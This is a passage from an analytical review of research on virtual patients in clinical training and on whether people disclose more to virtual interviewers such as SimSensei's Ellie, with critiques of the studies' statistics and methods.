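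DIANA most obviously lacked coherent conversation. In *Coherence Changes Gaze Behavior in Virtual Human Interactions*, Skarbez, Welch and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of coherence with 32 medical students and a virtual patient with stomach pain. They had planned to use speech recognition for the incoherent version, but it worked almost perfectly for some voices and hardly at all for others, so a hidden experimenter chose recorded replies for everyone, in a Wizard of Oz set-up. The experimenter answered half the students as quickly and accurately as possible and followed a schedule of mistakes for the other half, such as ignoring the student on the fourth exchange and giving an answer twice on the ninth.

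The mistakes made surprisingly little difference. Students rated the quality of the patient about the same in both versions. Skarbez and colleagues estimated a 79% probability that students with the incoherent patient moved their heads more and a 77% probability that they felt less strongly that the patient was watching them, where 50% would mean no evidence either way. More head movement would fit the experimenters' impression that these students fidgeted and looked around the room. Both probabilities are too low to support the paper's confident title.

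Skarbez and colleagues think students' motivation may have hidden a larger effect. Thirty of the 32 students said they would use the technology if they had it, and keen students may put up with a patient who repeats herself. The researchers did not report on empathy, so we don't know whether students would have been kinder to the more coherent patient. Patients that run on language models can understand pronouns and remember earlier details, which removes one reason for the clipped questions students asked DIANA. But even if a virtual patient answers coherently, students may still withhold comfort because they know it feels no pain.

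## Virtual psychiatric patients and later simulated patients

While the Florida group was testing DIANA, Patrick Kenny, Thomas Parsons, Jonathan Gratch and Albert Rizzo at the University of Southern California were building virtual patients with psychiatric complaints. Companion papers to their *Virtual Humans for Assisted Health Care* (2008) propose a library of such characters, covering many diagnoses, so that trainees at every level could practise interviewing. Kenny, Parsons and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual Justina*, point out that the range of conditions standardized patients can portray depends on which actors a school can find, a particular problem when the patient is an adolescent. The group deliberately gave its characters the patient's role, and Rizzo, Kenny and Parsons (2011), in *Intelligent Virtual Patients for Training Clinical Skills*, still considered virtual therapists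 "fraught with both technical and ethical concerns".

Such patients are harder to script than DIANA, because a psychiatric diagnosis depends much more on what patients say about their feelings, behaviour and past, and trainees approach those subjects in many different ways.

### Justin, a patient who did not want to talk

In *Virtual Patients for Clinical Therapist Skills Training*, Kenny, Parsons and colleagues (2007) describe the group's first virtual patient, Justin, a 16-year-old whose family forced him into therapy. Justin has conduct disorder, a persistent pattern of behaviour that violates other people's rights or the rules expected at that age. He has stolen, skipped school, broken into a car, started fights and been cruel to animals.

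A trainee spoke to Justin through a headset microphone, and a speech recogniser turned the words into text. Unlike DIANA's recogniser, it did not need to be trained on each user's voice. A second program then chose one of about 70 replies that the designers had written and recorded. They had linked the replies to more than 100 sample questions, and the program used these pairs to work out which words in a question tend to go with which words in an answer. For each new question, it estimated what a perfect answer would look like and picked the closest stored reply. It could therefore handle unfamiliar wording, but only if a suitable reply had already been written.

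A program then added gestures to the chosen reply according to fixed rules. For example, when Justin brushed off a question, he swung an arm outwards as if pushing the subject away. Finally, an animation system called SmartBody synchronised the gestures, gaze and lip movements with the recorded voice. This is procedural animation, in which software assembles the movements during the conversation instead of playing a finished film of each answer.

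When no stored reply fitted, Justin gave an evasive one. This suited the character, so trainees could easily mistake a software failure for Justin being difficult. Rizzo and colleagues explain that the project began without funding and reused a character from a military negotiation exercise, so they looked for a patient they could portray convincingly with limited technology. They chose a resistant teenager because such patients often answer slowly and use a small, stereotyped vocabulary.

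That ambiguity may do little harm in training, since beginners have to learn to sit through silence and try another approach. It makes research harder, because a believable conversation is not evidence that the software recognised what the trainee said. In one interview, the system did not recognise a question about hurting animals, but Justin happened to answer "Yes", so the trainee seemed to have uncovered a symptom.

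Three trainees tested Justin in half-hour interviews. They rated the resemblance to a real encounter at 5 or 6 out of 7, but some found the repeated answers and brush-offs frustrating. They recognised that Justin was resistant and had trouble at home and at school, but attributed this to a general behaviour problem and did not identify conduct disorder. Kenny and colleagues put this down to inexperience, because the trainees did not ask about all the relevant kinds of behaviour. The script may also have contributed, because it had little detail on Justin's family, friends or drug use, and trainees who tried asking about his family in a different way got the same replies.

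### Justina, who had to give usable answers

The group's next patient, Justina, was a teenage girl who had survived an assault and had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Kenny, Parsons and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Justina*, call PTSD "less forgiving" than conduct disorder. To diagnose it, a trainee has to find out about the traumatic event, flashbacks or bad dreams, avoidance of reminders, constant alertness, how long the symptoms have lasted and how they affect daily life. Justina therefore needed a relevant answer on each of these topics. The designers linked 459 questions to 116 replies. For instance, if a trainee asked whether she felt jumpy, Justina said she felt she had to watch her back all the time.

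When the software found no match, Justina said, "I don't get what you mean." A trainee might take that line from Justin as insolence. Avoiding the subject of the trauma is a symptom of PTSD, but failing to understand a simple question is not, so Justina's condition did much less to hide the software's failures.

Fifteen trainees interviewed Justina for 15 minutes each without knowing what condition she had. Seven were medical students, four psychiatry residents and four psychiatry fellows, though Rizzo and colleagues later described all fifteen as residents. The trainees asked between 45 and 91 questions each, with an average of 68.6, or about one every 13 seconds. About a third of the questions concerned rapport, greetings and clarification, and about a fifth concerned the assault.

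Of Justina's 1,066 replies, 411 were "I don't get what you mean", an average of 27 per trainee, or about one every half-minute. The software gave the same reply when a trainee pressed the microphone button and said nothing, so not every instance was a failure to understand speech. The speech recogniser worked less well for women's voices, and six of the fifteen trainees were women. On seven-point scales, trainees rated the system 4.5 for believability, just above the midpoint, and 5.3 for how frustrating it was to talk to. Most still thought it would be useful, and they found it very satisfying when Justina answered a question properly.

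Kenny and colleagues also tested whether trainees who asked more questions on a topic received more replies on it. The correlations were 0.45 for the trauma, 0.55 for reliving it and 0.56 for general conversation, but only 0.13 for constant alertness. They interpret the higher correlations as signs of a compatible exchange, including rapport. But the software selected replies to match questions, so the correlations mostly measure how well the matching worked. A cold trainee whose questions the software recognised would produce the same pattern as a kind one. With 15 people, the correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.78.

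The strongest correlation was between trainees' personalities and presence, the feeling of really being in the virtual setting. Before the interview, trainees completed a scale of absorption, the tendency to become lost in an experience, and another on how easily they become immersed in activities. Kenny and colleagues combined the two scores and found a correlation of 0.78 with presence (95% interval about 0.45 to 0.92), so some link is likely. However, the choice of questionnaires may partly explain it, because the immersion scale was designed to measure people's tendency to feel presence. A trainee can also feel present in a virtual office without feeling concern for the patient in it. The combined score had a weaker correlation of 0.40 with trainees' opinions of the encounter itself, and the interval for that correlation includes zero.

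The evaluation had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether trainees behave differently with a virtual patient than with a real one. Trainees asked a question every 13 seconds, but they probably repeated many that Justina had failed to understand, so the rate may not reflect the abrupt style that students adopted with DIANA. Kenny and colleagues planned a comparison with actors, but few actors could play a traumatised teenager, which was one reason for building Justina and would also have made the comparison difficult.

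### When students show a virtual patient more empathy

Kleinsmith, Rivera-Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding empathy training with virtual patients*, compared virtual patients with actors and found the opposite of Deladisma's result. Medical students early in their training met virtual patients in one session and actors in another, about a week apart. Both kinds of patient expressed concerns that invited sympathy. Outside observers rated the students' responses to the virtual patients as significantly more empathetic than their responses to the actors.

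Each student met both kinds of patient, so differences between groups of students cannot explain the result. But statistical significance does not indicate the size of the difference, so the result can't be compared directly with the deficit of about 0.7 standard deviations in Deladisma's study. The two results also need not conflict, because observers can judge empathy by different things. *ChatGPT as a Virtual Patient*, a 2025 study of the empathy that students express in writing, distinguishes between people's words, their posture and movement, and the sound of their voice. A student could choose kinder words for a virtual patient while sounding flatter and leaning in less.

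Kleinsmith and colleagues suggest that virtual patients put students under less pressure, giving them time to reflect on what they say. This is plausible, since an actor watches the student's face and an awkward pause can feel rude. Typing, where students use it, could have a similar effect, because they can revise a sentence before sending it and no tone of voice can make it sound rehearsed. The invitations to show sympathy are a less likely explanation, because both kinds of patient gave them. A virtual patient's expression of worry may still be easier to notice alone on a screen than in the middle of a lively conversation.

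Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the patient and its expressions of worry the same, having some students speak and others type, and varying how long they have to answer. If the advantage disappeared when students had to reply aloud within a few seconds, it would have come from extra time to compose an answer rather than from greater sympathy for a virtual patient.

A study without virtual patients provides some support for the explanation based on pressure. *Impact of simulated patient-based communication training vs. real patient-based communication training* compared three groups of third-year medical students, 146 in total. One group met an actor and knew it, another met an actor but believed the patient was real, and the third met a real patient. The groups' ratings of their own empathy did not differ significantly. But the patients rated students as less empathetic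 when the students had met a real patient or believed they had, possibly because those students felt more stress.

The two groups that met actors differed mainly in whether students believed the actor was a real patient. Students who believed this did worse, although they should have done better if students saved their comfort for people who were really suffering. This weakens the argument that students are cold to virtual patients simply because they know nobody is in pain. It doesn't refute it, since an actor is still a person who can be pleased or offended, even when students know they are meeting one. The ratings also came from the patients themselves, and the actors presumably knew what they had led students to believe, which could have affected their ratings.

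Not all later comparisons favour the virtual patient. *Could Empathy Be Taught?*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 study by Olsen and colleagues in which 42 nursing students practised both with a computer-based patient and in role-play. Empathy ratings were higher in role-play. The review scored the study's quality at 0.46, compared with 1.00 for the strongest trial. The empathy ratings also appear to come from students' reflections on the empathy they had displayed, and such self-ratings were a poor guide to observed empathy in the Florida display experiment.

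The empathy students feel may also differ from the empathy they show. *Virtual vs. standardized patients*, a 2026 comparison from child and adolescent psychiatry, asked students how much empathy they felt towards each patient. The kind of patient had a large effect on emotional empathy (partial η² = 0.45, meaning it explained 45% of the variation left after other measured effects were removed) and on the effort to understand the patient's point of view (0.29). These figures don't show the direction of either difference. The gap in emotional empathy was about the same for students who conducted the interview and those who only watched, so the difficulty of talking to a virtual patient is unlikely to be its main cause.

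### Does practice carry over to human patients?

Students may learn something useful from a virtual patient even if they treat it differently from an actor playing a patient. To test this, Foster, Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Using Virtual Patients to Teach Empathy*, randomly assigned 70 first-year medical students to one of three virtual patients, then scored the empathy in what they said to an actor. One group received feedback on how empathetic its responses were, another learned the patient's backstory, and a control group used a basic version. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average scores were 2.91 after feedback, 2.20 after the backstory and 2.27 in the control group.

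Only the difference between feedback and backstory was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The review lists 0.16 and 0.22 as the standard deviations for these two averages, but standard deviations that small would give a far smaller p-value. They are almost certainly standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. If so, the gap between the averages is about three-quarters of the typical spread between students, a medium to large effect.

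The trial is better evidence of transfer than the correlation of 0.49 between the two Florida examinations, because Foster and colleagues varied the practice students received and then measured their behaviour with a person. But every group practised with a virtual patient, so the result shows the value of feedback rather than of virtual patients themselves. A tutor who gave the same comments after an interview with an actor might do just as well. The control and backstory groups scored almost the same, which suggests that knowing more about a virtual patient's life does little by itself to make students kinder to the next person they meet.

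*A scoping review on the use of virtual patients for enhancing empathy* (December 2025) found that all 19 of its virtual-patient studies reported improved empathy. This is encouraging but a little suspicious, because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results. Even if students' empathy improved, they could still be warmer towards actors than towards virtual patients.

### Patients that run on language models

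A virtual patient that runs on a language model can answer remarks its designers did not anticipate, but it may not respond any differently when the trainee treats it well. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) tested this with two versions of virtual patients that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One version received only a description of its character. The other began guarded and revealed more as the trainee showed more skill.

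After each of the trainee's turns, the model gave four scores from 0 to 2. Three concerned empathy: showing understanding, responding with feeling and reflecting back what the patient had said. The fourth, exploration, measured how well the trainee invited the patient to say more. The system then increased the patient's openness by

0.2 × (0.15 + the three empathy scores + 3 × the exploration score),

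plus or minus a little random variation. At a total of 4.5 the patient began to share personal matters, and at 10 she could discuss the most painful ones, such as a relative's suicide. Until then the software withheld those facts from the model, so it could not reveal them too early.

The weights came from an analysis of about 2,000 hours of real psychotherapy. With these weights, a trainee who asked good questions could hear the patient's worst memories without offering any comfort. Ignoring the random variation, a turn with full marks for exploration and none for empathy adds 1.23, so four such turns unlock personal matters and nine unlock everything. A turn with full marks for responding with feeling, but nothing else, adds only 0.43, so it takes eleven of them to reach the first threshold. Conversations with this version averaged about 14 turns.

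Thirteen licensed practitioners and seven clinical students held 80 conversations with the two versions, without knowing which was which. The adaptive patient opened up steadily, almost entirely in response to exploration, while the simpler version's openness stayed about the same. The design partly produced this contrast, because the simpler version had access to every painful topic from the start and was not instructed to withhold anything. The same language model wrote the patient's replies, scored the trainees and rated how much the patient had disclosed, although in earlier checks its scores had agreed well with those of trained human raters.

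Like Justin, this adaptive patient is guarded at first, but its reluctance depends on what the trainee does rather than concealing a failure to understand, and good interviewing can overcome it. Students may have been brusque with DIANA because politeness had no effect, in which case such a patient should change their behaviour. If they were brusque because they knew DIANA had no feelings, it should change their questions more than their sympathy, especially since the formula rewards questions so heavily.

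In *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News*, Hauck, Schell and colleagues (2026) showed seven experienced clinicians two scenes of a virtual patient learning of a lung cancer diagnosis, one with moderate facial expressions and one with strong ones. The average realism rating was 5.26 for both scenes, and only one clinician noticed that the face had changed. The clinicians instead noticed differences in wording and voice, and four said that gestures and posture would add more realism than facial expression alone. The study provides limited evidence about behaviour because the clinicians pressed a button to play recorded lines and did not have to comfort the patient themselves. The pre-generated dialogue also differed slightly in wording between the two scenes.

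A patient with a physical body might restore some of the missing nonverbal behaviour. *Self-experienced empathetic behaviour patterns in medical students during virtual patient encounters* compared a patient on a computer with a social robot that used a language model. Students felt that the robot encouraged them to engage more empathetically. The two patients differed in body and conversation, so either difference could explain the result. Students' impressions also may not match what an observer would see.

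The studies of the adaptive patient, the bad-news patient and the robot all compare one artificial patient with another. Clipped questions are probably rarer with such patients than with DIANA, but none of these studies measures whether students speak to them as they would to an actor. The differences in leaning forward, tone of voice and comforting touch found in older studies remain largely untested with these patients, and a typed interview cannot test them. Kleinsmith's students had already expressed more empathy in words to virtual patients than to actors in 2015, so a deficit in such empathy was not inevitable even before language models.

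## Experiments that change only who patients think is listening

Patients who talk to a virtual interviewer may have something to hide, unlike students practising on a virtual patient. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues predicted that people would hold back less if they thought no human was listening. To test this, they gave all participants the same virtual interviewer but varied what they told them about who was listening.

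### The SimSensei experiment

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist, a classified advertising website. The participants were not real patients. They took part as if they were being admitted to a clinic or hospital, according to *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), a news release from the researchers' university.

Each participant talked to SimSensei's animated interviewer, a woman called Ellie. Ellie began with easy questions, such as where the participant came from, then asked about symptoms and ended with happier subjects, such as what the participant was most proud of. She nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered brief sympathy ("I'm sorry to hear that").

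Before the interview, an experimenter told each participant one of two stories, assigned at random. In the computer story, Ellie used artificial intelligence, speech recognition and "a complex series of equations" to choose her replies. In the human story, Ellie was "like a puppet" controlled by a colleague in another room, who would see and hear the participant on a screen and choose from prerecorded questions and responses. In both stories, the experimenter promised anonymity and said that nobody else would be in the room, but only the human story included a live audience.

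The researchers also varied what actually controlled Ellie. In some sessions, a hidden operator decided when she should speak, nod, sympathise or ask a follow-up question. In the others, software that had learned from operators' earlier choices made those decisions. Some participants were therefore told that Ellie was a computer when a person was controlling her, and others were told that a person was controlling her when the software was.

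Participants then filled in three questionnaires. The first measured fear of negative evaluation during the interview, with statements about fearing that the interviewer would notice one's shortcomings. The second measured impression management indirectly, with flattering statements about oneself that few people could honestly endorse in full. It also included a self-deception scale, which measured flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves. The third measured how usable participants found the system. The table gives the average total scores.

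| Measure | Heard the computer story | Heard the human story | Operator in control | Software in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.19 | 17.95 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 57.68 | 58.38 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | 69.03 | 66.29 |
| Usability (0–100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 73.85 | 67.16 |

People who were told a computer controlled Ellie reported less fear (p = 0.03) and less impression management (p = 0.05). Whether a person or software actually controlled Ellie had no significant effect on either. However, participants rated usability lower when the software was in control (p = 0.003), probably because it made more mistakes. Gratch and colleagues were encouraged that these mistakes did not make people noticeably more afraid.

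That last result could have missed an effect of real control as large as the effect of the story, about 2 points. The 95% interval for the effect of real control, calculated from the averages and their standard errors, runs from about 1.1 points less fear with the software to 2.6 points more.

### How large the effect on fear was

The conference paper gives the effect of the story on fear as d = 0.75, which is close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. Its other figures imply about half that. The paper reports a test statistic of F(1, 130) = 4.90, where F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups of about equal size, d is roughly twice the square root of F divided by the second number in the brackets:

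d ≈ 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39.

The averages, which differ by 2.07 points, give almost the same answer. The analysis of fear included 134 people, or about 67 per group. Multiplying the standard errors by the square root of 67 gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, and 2.07 divided by 5.4 is 0.38. A d of 0.75 would have required an F of about 18. The printed effect size for impression management, 0.37, is much closer to the 0.33 that its F value implies, so 0.75 is probably an isolated error.

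A d of about 0.4 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the person told a human was listening would report more fear about 61 times in 100. That would be 50 times if what people were told had no effect, and 70 if d were 0.75. The 95% interval for d is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.73. The interval for impression management runs from about zero to 0.66.

Both results are also close to the threshold for statistical significance. The usual correction for testing two main outcomes would have required each p-value to be below 0.025, and neither is. However, Gratch and colleagues had correctly predicted the direction of both effects. This is modest evidence that believing a human is listening makes people somewhat more guarded.

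The wording of the fear questionnaire may account for part of the difference. Someone who thinks the interviewer is a program may deny being afraid that it would notice their shortcomings simply because they doubt that a program can notice them. This would lower their score without making them more willing to talk. The impression-management scale avoids this problem because its statements are not about the interviewer. However, participants filled it in after the interview, so it measures how they presented themselves on a form rather than what they told Ellie.

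### Why the exclusions matter

Of the 239 recruits, 145 remained in the main analyses. Gratch and colleagues first excluded 21 sessions in which the hidden operator had found out which story the participant had heard. They also asked participants after the interview whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie, and excluded those whose answer did not match the story. This left 154 people, 77 for each story. The software broke down in nine of the remaining sessions, leaving 145. Eleven of these people did not complete the fear questionnaire, so that analysis has 134.

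By subtraction, about 64 people failed the belief check, or 29% of those left after the first exclusion. Removing them weakens the main advantage of random assignment, which is that the two groups contain similar kinds of people. Whether someone believes a story depends partly on their personality, so the people who believed one story may differ from those who believed the other. Removing them still seems sensible in one respect, since a person who did not believe the story cannot show what belief does.

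An invented example shows how this could create an effect. Suppose 50 anxious people and 50 relaxed people hear each story, and the anxious ones always score 22 for fear while the relaxed ones always score 14. The average is 18 for both stories, so the story has no effect. Now suppose anxious people are more likely to suspect a hidden observer. Among those who hear the human story, 10 anxious and 20 relaxed people don't believe it. Among those who hear the computer story, 20 anxious and 10 relaxed people don't believe it. If the researchers remove the disbelievers, 70 people remain for each story, but the average is now 18.57 for the human story and 17.43 for the computer story. The exclusions alone have created a gap of 1.14 points, more than half the gap that Gratch and colleagues found.

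Another difficulty is that participants answered the check after the interview, which could have changed their answers. Someone told that a human was controlling Ellie might well have decided she was automatic after watching her make clumsy mistakes, or after feeling at ease with her. Removing the people who changed their minds because they felt at ease would leave that group more fearful than it had been at the start.

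There is no evidence that this happened, and the bias could also have gone the other way. Gratch and colleagues do not report how many people failed the check under each story. The standard remedy is to analyse everyone according to the story they heard, whether or not they believed it. Including the people who didn't believe it usually makes an effect look smaller, but it keeps the groups comparable. The difference in fear would be much more convincing if it remained in such an analysis.

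### Sadness and willingness to disclose

Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they needed more objective measures than questionnaires. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues added two such measures in a second paper on the same experiment, published later in 2014 in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

The first was a rating by an outside observer. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a magazine article about the journal paper, the observer judged how willing participants were to disclose from their responses to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family. The observer rated participants who thought that only a computer was listening as more willing. Abrams mentions two searching questions, one about something the participant felt guilty about and another about an event they would like to erase from memory.

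The second measure came from video recordings of participants' faces. Those who had been told a computer was listening showed more intense expressions of sadness. The researchers interpret this as people letting their feelings show when they think nobody is watching. This is plausible, since people often hide sadness from strangers. But facial expressions alone don't rule out the possibility that these participants felt sadder, perhaps because they were talking about sadder things or because confiding in a machine is lonely.

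The observer's rating is the most direct evidence in either paper that belief affects what people reveal, and it does not rely on participants' descriptions of themselves. Its value depends on whether the observer could tell which story a participant had heard. Some participants talked about the people next door, and a remark like that during the interview would have revealed which story they had heard. A rating of willingness to disclose does not establish that the answers were true, although news reports described participants as more honest.

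The two papers describe the same experiment, so the journal paper does not replicate the conference paper. The belief-check problem also affects the new measures if the researchers compared the same selected groups. If the people who accepted the computer story were more open to begin with, that could explain both the sadder faces and the higher ratings.

### What the experiment did not compare

Many accounts of the study wrongly describe it as comparing virtual humans with real ones. Abrams opens a release by reporting that patients are more willing to disclose to virtual humans "than actual ones", but later describes the two stories correctly. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), a news item from the researchers' own institute, compares virtual humans with "an actual human health professional". Hatmaker writes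 in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* that people are "far more likely" to confide in a virtual human than in a real one.

Every participant in the experiment talked to Ellie, and the two groups differed only in whether they thought a person was controlling her and listening. No one talked to a human interviewer face to face, so the experiment cannot show whether people tell Ellie more than they would tell a doctor. A doctor might learn less because the patient is embarrassed, or more because the doctor is better at following up a hesitant answer.

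The condition in which participants think a human is listening is also a poor substitute for seeing an ordinary clinician. Patients can see a clinician's face and usually know why the clinician is there. Participants in this condition were told that a stranger was watching them on a screen and speaking through the virtual human, which some people might find more unpleasant than a normal conversation. One participant complained, "It was weird, like, I don't even know these people." If the hidden audience caused the discomfort, the experiment may exaggerate how much people fear being judged by a clinician they can see.

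The mistake also appears in the research literature. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, cite the journal paper as showing that people were more willing to disclose mental health information to virtual humans than to real ones. They use this as part of the case for an AI agent that collects feedback after meetings and passes it to colleagues. The original experiment supports such a system less than they suggest. It had no human interviewer, and participants who were told they were talking to a computer were reassured because no human was supposed to be listening, whereas people who give feedback to this agent expect their colleagues to receive it, even if without their name.

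Some of the confusion comes from the original wording. Gratch and colleagues conclude that automated virtual humans "are able to reduce" fear and impression management, but they don't always repeat that the comparison is with the same character supposedly operated by a human. They are more careful in their discussion, where they note that nobody had yet directly compared such virtual interviewers with traditional questionnaires, and that a virtual human might cause more impression management than a form does.

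These experiments give clinics that already use an automatic interviewer some reason to tell patients plainly that nobody is listening live, if that is true. Choosing between Ellie and a nurse requires other evidence.

### Other experiments with a changed label

Two earlier belief experiments measured disclosure more directly and found no effect. In both, researchers from Duisburg and Los Angeles, including Gratch, used the Rapport Agent, the nodding virtual woman that Appel and colleagues compared with a text window.

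von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2010), in *It doesn't matter what you are!*, told half of their 83 participants that the character was a computer program and the other half that it copied the movements of another participant in a different room. Within each half, the character nodded for some people and only blinked, breathed and shifted posture for others. It asked about the previous day, about the characteristics people were most proud of, and about the biggest disappointment in their lives. The researchers counted the characteristics that people mentioned. They also sorted the disappointments into three categories: no real answer, a disappointment with little lasting effect, and one with a lasting effect, such as the death of a brother.

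People's beliefs about who was listening changed neither the number of characteristics they revealed nor the intimacy of the disappointments they described. Nodding had more effect, at least on how much they said. They spoke an average of 226 words when the character nodded and 119 when it did not. But they did not reveal more characteristics or more intimate disappointments when it nodded, so it is not clear that they disclosed more by talking longer.

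Appel and colleagues asked 90 people the same three questions and also found that believing a human was listening had no effect on the number of words, the number of characteristics or the intimacy of the answers. This particularly surprised them because the questions were so personal. Participants reported stronger social presence when told the listener was human, which suggests that they had taken in the story. But Appel and colleagues warn that the presence scale referred explicitly to a real person, so the instructions alone may have raised the scores.

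These results contradict the SimSensei experiment less than they appear to. If belief had an effect of d = 0.4 on disclosure, a study with 83 or 90 people would detect it a little less than half the time. Two such studies would both miss it about three times in ten. Sorting answers into three broad categories also makes a small difference easier to miss.

The experiments also differed in who was supposedly listening. In SimSensei, it was a member of the research team watching what resembled a medical interview. In the two earlier experiments, it was another participant with no authority, and people may worry less about the opinion of an equal. In the 2010 study, the supposed partner saw only an animated character in the participant's place. Appel's participants thought their partner could see them on live video, yet their belief about who was listening still had no effect on disclosure, so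 being visible to another person is probably not enough to make people hold back.

The findings on emotion conflict more directly. In von der Pütten and colleagues' experiment, people who thought they were talking to a program felt more scared and ashamed afterwards than those who thought they were talking to a person (p = 0.022). This effect is in the opposite direction to the SimSensei effect on fear and a little larger, at about half the typical spread between people.

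The two questionnaires measured different things. One asked about emotions in general and the other about fear of the interviewer's opinion, and a person could feel uneasy about confiding in a silent program without worrying that it thinks badly of them. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, because von der Pütten and colleagues tested 20 numerical outcomes for an effect of belief and only this one was significant. About one false positive is expected in 20 tests. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people always find a computer more comforting.

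Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used a competitive interview for a mock job. Participants smiled more and filled more silences when they thought the interviewer was human, perhaps to make a good impression. That would fit the lower impression management among SimSensei participants who were told they were talking to a computer. The study provides little evidence about whether people also tell a supposed computer more, because job applicants have strong reasons to hide weaknesses from any interviewer whose report might reach the employer.

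Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), in *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, studied how disclosure affects the person who discloses. Participants had an emotional or a factual conversation with a partner whom the researchers introduced as a chatbot or a person. Disclosing emotions had equivalent effects with either partner. This suggests that people can benefit from talking without believing that a human is listening, but it doesn't show whether they disclose more when they think the listener is a computer.

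### What the pooled studies add

Pooling studies should help with small samples, but only if the studies measure the same thing. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that avatars, which represent people, had more social influence than agents, which are controlled by programs. Zhou and colleagues object that this analysis combined opinions, emotions, task performance and physiological reactions into a single measure of influence.

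The objection is especially important for disclosure, because stronger social influence from a human could either reduce or increase it. People might say less because they are more afraid of a human's judgement, or more because they have a greater wish to confide in a human. The overall result of Fox and colleagues therefore supports the general idea that belief matters, but it gives no reason to expect people to disclose more to what they believe is a computer.

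Zhou and colleagues analysed disclosure separately and found an average difference of almost zero across 21 measurements in nine studies. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 11 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one, though this ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand. The upper end of their 95% interval, 0.21, is about half of SimSensei's effect on fear, so an effect on disclosure as large as the one on fear seems unlikely to be typical.

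Some of the nine studies in the meta-analysis did not isolate belief, because the human and artificial partners also differed in voice or appearance. There could also be a benefit for especially shameful subjects even though the average effect is near zero. Gratch and colleagues cite earlier research in which computer questionnaires increased disclosure most when the information was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. Asking people about their proudest characteristic is not a good test of that, and even a question about disappointment lets them choose a safe answer. An experiment that asked about drug use or suicidal thoughts would be more informative about clinical interviews.

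### When the computer is a language model

SimSensei's computer story described a program that uses equations to choose its next line. People who use language models every day may imagine something different when told an interviewer is "AI", such as a system that understands them, remembers what they say and sends it to a company. So the word may be less reassuring now than it was in 2014.

Some evidence suggests that the exact label matters. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on disclosure to chatbots and voice assistants, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant". If only the absence of a human mattered, people should have been equally willing to disclose to the algorithm and the assistant. But the study concerned recommendation systems, and people may be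 more relaxed about revealing their tastes than their symptoms. It also measured willingness to disclose, not what people revealed in a conversation.

People also differ in their prior beliefs about machines. Cox describes work by Sundar and Kim in which people who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more likely to give personal information to a conversational system. Telling patients that an interviewer is automated could therefore encourage some and worry others. These reactions might cancel out in an average effect near zero, like the one Zhou and colleagues found.

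A chatbot's memory may matter as much as its label. In another of Cox's studies, people who used a chatbot that kept no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged. One compared the experience to writing a journal with helpful prompts. A chatbot that recalls earlier remarks precisely can raise privacy concerns and may make people feel more judged. These findings fit Gratch and colleagues' explanation for SimSensei, since people seem to relax when they think nobody is forming a lasting opinion of them. They also suggest that a language-model interviewer could lose this advantage by mentioning what a patient admitted in an earlier session, even if no human is listening.

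Repeated use could erode the benefit in other ways. Gratch and colleagues measured fear and impression management immediately after a single interview. They cite a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which patients became more likely over time to give socially desirable answers to a virtual human, and less likely to give them to a text-based system. A patient who meets the same agent every week might start to care about making a good impression on it, even while knowing it is a program.

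To test this with a language-model interviewer, researchers could give everyone the same agent and separately vary whether participants are told that a human controls it and whether they are told that a human will see their answers. The SimSensei study varied both together. The most realistic case for a hospital is an automatic interviewer whose transcript goes to the patient's own doctor. If patients in that condition disclosed no more than those who thought a doctor was watching live, automating the interviewer would do little to make hospital patients more honest.

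## The same interview given by a person and by a virtual agent

None of the SimSensei participants met a human interviewer. Researchers who have compared a virtual interviewer with a real one disagree about which does better. Much of the disagreement arises because they chose different topics, interviewed different people and counted different things as openness.

### Mental health interviews

Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima (2018), in *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews*, had 55 Japanese university students each complete two interviews, one with a virtual woman on a screen and one with a male clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. The order was random, with 28 students meeting the agent first and 27 meeting the psychologist first. During the agent interview, students sat alone, spoke into a microphone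 and clicked a mouse to advance the conversation.

After both interviews, students rated their rapport with each interviewer on three five-point scales. The psychologist averaged 4.4 for getting their meaning across, 4.2 for emotional understanding and 4.4 for trust. The agent averaged 2.7, 2.4 and 2.3. Yokotani and colleagues had predicted that the agent would score higher, because in earlier studies people felt more rapport with a virtual interviewer, secretly run by a human operator, than with a semi-professional human one. They suggest that an agent is less likely to surpass an expert interviewer than a novice.

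What students admitted depended on the topic. The table shows how many reported enough symptoms for a diagnosis.

| Condition | To the agent | To the psychologist | To both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past major depression | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Current social phobia | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hypomanic episode, ever | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Alcohol abuse, past year | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Alcohol dependence, past year | 12 | 9 | 7 |
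| Current anorexia or bulimia | 4 | 0 | 0 |

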